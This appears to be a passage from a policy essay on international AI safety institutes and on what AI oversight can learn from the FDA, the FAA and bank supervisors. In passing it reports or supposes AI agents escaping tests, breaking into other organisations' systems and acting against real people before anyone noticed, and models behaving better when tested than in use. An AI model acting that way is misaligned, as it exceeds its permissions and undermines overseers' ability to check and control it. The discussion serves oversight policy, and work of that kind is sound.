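Such a channel could matter in an emergency. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. Officials in Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A quick message that it was an accident, with the technical details needed to stop the agent, could prevent retaliation.

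American officials can send the message only if they know what has happened. In July, AISI's agents acted against real people for up to three days before the institute noticed, and a company might take longer to tell its government. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. If developers comply, American officials will have information to pass on.

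None of this lets either government inspect the other's developers or makes a developer change a model before release. An incident channel deals with incidents after they happen. The dialogue could achieve more in the long run, because fear of losing to China is one of the main arguments against regulating American developers. That argument would be much weaker if each government could verify that the other was holding its companies to similar limits, but this would require far more access than either country gives its allies.

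### Shared science and its limits

Shared methods can stay in use after the politics that produced them change. When the White House held back new models, the institutes that had adopted AISI's software kept using it. The network's guidance is also well timed, because American developers have until 31 December to hire outside auditors under the White House pledge. Auditors who depart from published international practice will have to explain why. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers to evaluate their riskiest models with up-to-date methods, and the Commission could use the guidance to argue that a developer's tests fell short.

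The network has also been more durable than one might expect. According to Yoo, its members agreed in July 2025 that their diverging national policies shouldn't prevent joint research, and the United States has remained a member despite its dislike of the word "safety".

Sceptics can answer that none of this takes a decision away from a developer. The guidance builds on an American document, and NIST says the American office's contributions drew on work "in close concert with industry", so companies may already be shaping the standards they are judged by. When one member's government cut off another member's testers, a minister's lobbying ended the hold, and there was no public sign that the network did anything about it, even though Britain coordinates the network.

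France advises asking what result would change the next decision, which is a good test of the network too. If Kenya's or Canada's institute found a serious flaw in a new American model, it could only tell the developer. Better science would make the finding more convincing, but the developer would still decide what to do about it. On the evidence so far, the sceptics are right that the institutes have little power over developers. The larger shift in power in 2026 was between governments, as Washington gained control over which of its allies could see a new model.

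Shared science would matter more if it reached officials who can act on it. In June, Commerce took Fable 5 offline after a report from Amazon, and Anthropic could plausibly reply that weaker models did the same thing. Commerce would have had a much better basis for that decision, or a good reason not to make it, if British and American testers had issued a joint finding that used agreed methods and compared Fable with its rivals. AISI could influence an American developer this way without any legal power, provided that Washington gives it access to the model and wants its findings.

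## How aviation, medicines and bank regulators check richer firms

Long before AI, governments supervised companies much richer than their regulators, and people who want stronger AI oversight often cite three American examples. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI regulation should be modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether an aircraft design is safe to fly. A few months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cited the supervisors who work inside banks. Others want an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company can sell a medicine.

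None of these regulators comes close to matching the firms it oversees. The drug-review figures below come from the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*, and the number of aviation auditors is an estimate from *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024). Each regulator also oversees many firms besides the one listed.

| Regulator | Staff | Yearly spending | One firm it oversees (2024) | What helps offset the gap |
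| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDA, drug review | 5,153 full-time equivalents (2025) | $1.76 billion (2025) | Pfizer: about 81,000 staff, $64 billion revenue | The company must prove its case before sale |
| FAA, aviation safety | About 1,800 auditors (2024) | About $1.7 billion (2024) | Boeing: about 172,000 staff, $67 billion revenue | Approval before flight, with manufacturers' staff doing much of the checking |
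| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, banks | Roughly 3,500 (2024) | About $1.2 billion (2024) | JPMorgan Chase: about 317,000 staff, $178 billion revenue | Year-round access to internal records |

Stein and colleagues compared nine oversight regimes, mostly American. They found that public bodies do more of the auditing themselves when failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks are uncertain and a company's claims are expensive to verify. To estimate how many staff AI oversight would need, they scaled each regulator's staff to the size of the American AI industry, which they put at $25 billion. They got 600 to 900 people using aviation's staffing level and 100 to 200 using that of medical devices, so they concluded that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds.

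OpenAI and Anthropic alone now take in about four times that $25 billion a year. An auditor's workload depends on the number of models and risks, and Stein and colleagues warn that industry size is a rough guide, so it would be a mistake to quadruple the estimate. A few hundred people is still a reasonable target. Britain's AISI, with just over 100 technical staff, is near the bottom of the range, and the EU's enforcement team of 38 is well below it.

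### Making the drug company prove its case

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States has to produce the evidence itself. It tests the drug on animals, then on a small number of people to look for toxic effects, and finally on larger groups of patients to find out whether it works. The FDA follows these trials as they happen. The company then submits a huge dossier and can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

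Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation, meaning required testing combined with a veto. The veto lets the FDA insist on a better trial, because the company needs the results to get approval, and the trial gives the FDA solid evidence for its decision.

This arrangement offsets most of the resource gap. The company pays for the trials, which cost far more than reviewing them. If the results are unclear, the drug stays off the market, so the FDA doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous. But if AISI's tests are inconclusive, the developer can release the model anyway.

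Companies also have a reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, because their profits depend on drugs it hasn't approved yet. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts this with technology regulation, where rich firms often budget for fines as an annual cost.

The FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company runs further studies, but its leverage weakens once the drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments. A regulator that approves an AI model in return for a promise of later safety work could face the same problem.

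### Who pays for the review, and how long it takes

Since 1992, drug companies have paid for much of the FDA's work. In the 2026 financial year, an application with clinical data cost $4,682,003, and the company owed another $442,213 a year for each approved product, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA's Annual Prescription Drug Fees Rise to Fund Reviews and Staffing*. In 2025 the FDA spent $1.360 billion of these fees on drug review, along with $399 million of public money, so the industry's share was:

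$1.360 billion ÷ $1.759 billion ≈ 77%

Altogether, the FDA spent about $341,000 per full-time post, almost exactly what IFP estimates for an AI tester.

Several rules stop a drug company from buying a favourable decision. The company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. The FDA pools the fees, so reviewers don't depend on any one applicant. Congress authorises the total, and the FDA can collect fees only if it spends a minimum of public money on reviews, about $288 million in 2025.

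The industry still has influence as a group. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry, including review deadlines. The American Action Forum's *Primer* credits these agreements with making reviews shorter and more predictable. The current agreement expires on 30 September 2027, and the FDA can't collect fees without a new one. The industry group BIO (2026) says that, as past expiry dates approached, layoff notices were ready for thousands of reviewers. This makes it hard for the FDA to resist the industry's demands for faster reviews.

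This dependence is growing. According to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026), fees across the whole agency rose by about 32% between 2021 and 2026, while public funding rose by 4%. Fees now make up just over half of the FDA's $7.1 billion budget. An AI regulator could avoid some of this pressure if its fees came from a law that didn't need renewing.

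The most common complaint about the FDA is delay. Amodei says drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. But trials take up most of that time, and the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) notes that most drugs that enter human testing fail. Shorter trials would bring good drugs to patients sooner, but they would also let through some that don't work.

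The evidence on medical devices is less favourable to the FDA. RealClearHealth's *The FDA’s AI Double-Talk* (2026), an opinion piece, cites a review of AI devices for eye disease that found 97% were available in the EU and 8% in the United States. It also reports that a skin cancer detection device was authorised in Europe three years earlier than in the United States. Some companies may not have applied to the FDA, and earlier availability doesn't show that a device works. Even so, gaps this large suggest that some American patients waited for useful tools.

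### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

An aircraft maker needs approval before airlines can fly a new design, but the FAA has too few engineers to check every part and calculation. It therefore authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to review designs, witness tests and certify that parts meet the rules on its behalf, while the manufacturer pays their salaries. This lets the FAA use people who know the aircraft well and keep its own staff for the riskiest features, but it works only if the FAA can tell which features those are.

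The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down automatically when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Faulty readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total. By then, Brundage and colleagues report, the FAA was letting Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In an internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA said they felt undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. When technical experts objected, managers often overruled them to protect the schedule.

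The FAA had the legal power to refuse approval, and Boeing had to show that the aircraft was safe. Neither helped, because the FAA relied on evidence from people whose careers depended on Boeing. Boeing also made the software more powerful during development, and many FAA engineers didn't know.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) praises DO-178, an aviation standard that requires a fully traceable record of how a company develops flight software, and argues that AI regulation lacks anything comparable. But a standard for checking software against its specification can't catch a dangerous assumption in the specification. The MAX software did what Boeing had designed it to do, but the design wrongly assumed that crews would recognise a fault and correct it within seconds.

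Congress passed reforms in 2020 that limited self-certification of safety-critical systems, strengthened whistleblower protection and made it illegal for managers to interfere with employees acting for the FAA. The FAA had already taken back the final safety check on each new MAX. After a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA capped production of the aircraft at 38 a month. It began to hand some of the final checks back to Boeing in September 2025 and raised the cap to 42 the next month.

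A production limit costs Boeing money every month and takes few officials to enforce, so it does more to offset the FAA's small size than more paperwork would. Legal liability was slower. In 2021, almost two years after the second crash, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation, to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. The settlement may discourage other companies from lying to regulators.

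Auditors under the White House pledge would face a milder form of the same conflict of interest, because the developers choose and pay them.

### Examiners inside the bank

Bank supervisors rely mainly on continuous access to the banks. At the largest American banks, teams of examiners follow a single bank all year, often from desks in its own building. They read its internal risk reports and question its staff, so they can notice a problem long before it appears in the published accounts. Banks also file hundreds of figures with regulators every quarter, so examiners don't have to collect that data themselves. Carpenter and Ezell's figure of over 60,000 government bank examiners is probably too high, because the official job category they rely on also covers people who work for banks.

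*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) attributes the success of bank supervision to three things besides access. The state or a compulsory levy pays the supervisors, so a bank can't cut off their salaries after a disagreement. They can escalate from a question to a warning and then an order. They can also act, for example by blocking a dividend or making the bank raise more capital.

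The Federal Reserve also runs stress tests on large banks. It describes an imaginary crisis, such as a deep recession, and calculates whether each bank would have enough capital to survive it. It publishes the results, and a bank with larger projected losses has to hold more capital. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes similar tests and safety buffers for frontier AI.

Bank examiners' ratings and findings are secret. Publishing a poor rating could make customers rush to withdraw their money, which could destroy a bank that still had time to recover. But secrecy means customers can't press the bank to fix its problems, and the public can't tell whether supervisors are doing their job.

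Silicon Valley Bank's collapse showed how bank supervision can fail. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed it the next day.

According to the Federal Reserve's own review, Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but made no formal finding about them until November 2022. They started drafting an enforcement agreement in August 2022 and hadn't finished it when the bank collapsed seven months later.

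The supervisors had access and legal powers. But Congress had loosened the rules for banks of this size in 2018, and staff told the review that they had since felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before drawing conclusions. Unlike drug regulators, who require a company to prove that its product is safe, the supervisors in effect had to prove that the bank was unsafe. The bank had also tripled in size in two years, and its supervision hadn't kept up.

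A stress test might not have helped. Silicon Valley Bank wasn't due to take one until 2024, and the Federal Reserve's main crisis scenario in 2022 and 2023 had very low interest rates, the opposite of what sank the bank. Carpenter and Ezell similarly note that tests before the 2008 financial crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. They expect AI testers, too, to look mainly for dangers that somebody has already thought of.

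Something similar happened in Switzerland that month, when Credit Suisse collapsed over a weekend. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the Swiss regulator had been worried for years and had used many of its powers, but never its strongest one.

Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. This is much better access than a tester gets just before launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that the plan doesn't give evaluators independent pay, a route for escalating concerns or the power to stop anything, though the American bank supervisors had all three and still acted too late.

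### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A pill stays the same after approval, so the FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients. But an AI model keeps changing as its developer retrains it and customers connect it to new tools, and either kind of change may make it more dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a regulator would have to decide which changes count as a new product. If every change needed approval, the queue would be very long, but if few did, the regulator's evidence would soon be out of date.

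The speed of AI releases makes this worse. The FDA aims to review most standard applications for new drugs in about ten months, but OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 in about three. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. The developer would also state in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next step. They admit that the two durations alone are weak evidence of safety, since a long review can still be a bad one. But a rise in unanswered questions from one model to the next would be a clear warning.

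Tests for frontier AI are also less mature than tests for drugs. Doctors have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades and know how to measure it. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what a frontier model might do, and a model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use. This weakens the case for copying the FDA's burden of proof, because without reliable tests a regulator can only approve models on weak evidence or block nearly all of them. Even *Certified Safe* (2024), which favours approval regulation for frontier AI, recommends doing a good deal of groundwork first.

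*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* adds that delay harms people too, such as patients who would have benefited from faster diagnosis. The Cato Institute (2026) fears that officials would use an approval system to punish companies they dislike. The February blacklisting of Anthropic makes that worry reasonable, though it happened without an approval system.

An approval system also does nothing about harm before release. An abandoned drug does no harm on a shelf, but a thief can copy an unreleased AI model, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during internal tests. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for some training runs, or even to operate a large data centre. Bank supervision suits this problem better, because examiners oversee a bank's everyday activities whether or not it is launching anything.

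The FDA gets a lot of help that an AI regulator wouldn't. Insurers usually refuse to pay for unapproved drugs, and doctors who prescribe carelessly can lose their licences. Companies would also struggle to sell a medicine widely without anyone noticing. The largest AI training runs are also hard to hide because they need huge data centres, but a small team can modify an open-weight model on rented chips without telling anyone.
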